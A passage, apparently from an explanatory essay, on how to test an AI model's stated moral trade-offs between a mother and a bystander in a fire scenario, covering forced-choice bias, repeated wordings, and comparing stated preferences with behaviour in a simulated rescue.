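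Making a model choose "A" or "B" also prevents it from answering that two outcomes are equally bad. Given that option, a model might treat the mother and the bystander alike, as most people in Bigman and Gray's study did with victims of different ages. A forced choice would then produce an exchange rate even though the model has no preference. To check for this, the wisher could give the model the six hard pairs in both orders and in five wordings, with and without the option of a tie. Repeating each version twenty times makes 2,400 questions. She should use the exact version of the model she plans to rely on. The study of AI models used ones from early 2025 or before, so their trade-offs are a poor guide to those of current systems.

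Even stable answers are only stated preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge, and not *revealed* preferences, which researchers infer from choices. A model that gives excellent answers about burns could still fail when running a sprinkler system while smoke fills a corridor, because it also has to notice the bystander, predict where the fire will spread and keep track of several instructions.

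The wisher can let the model control a simulated rescue many times, varying the danger to the bystander, and record who gets burned. This shows how much danger he must be in before the model protects him instead of her mother. If the model, when asked, rates the same large burn as worse for him than for her mother, but in the simulation protects her mother until his risk is five times as high, its stated exchange rate is wrong for this purpose. Before changing any weights, she should check whether the model detected the bystander. If it didn't, it needs better information, which a new partiality weight would not provide.
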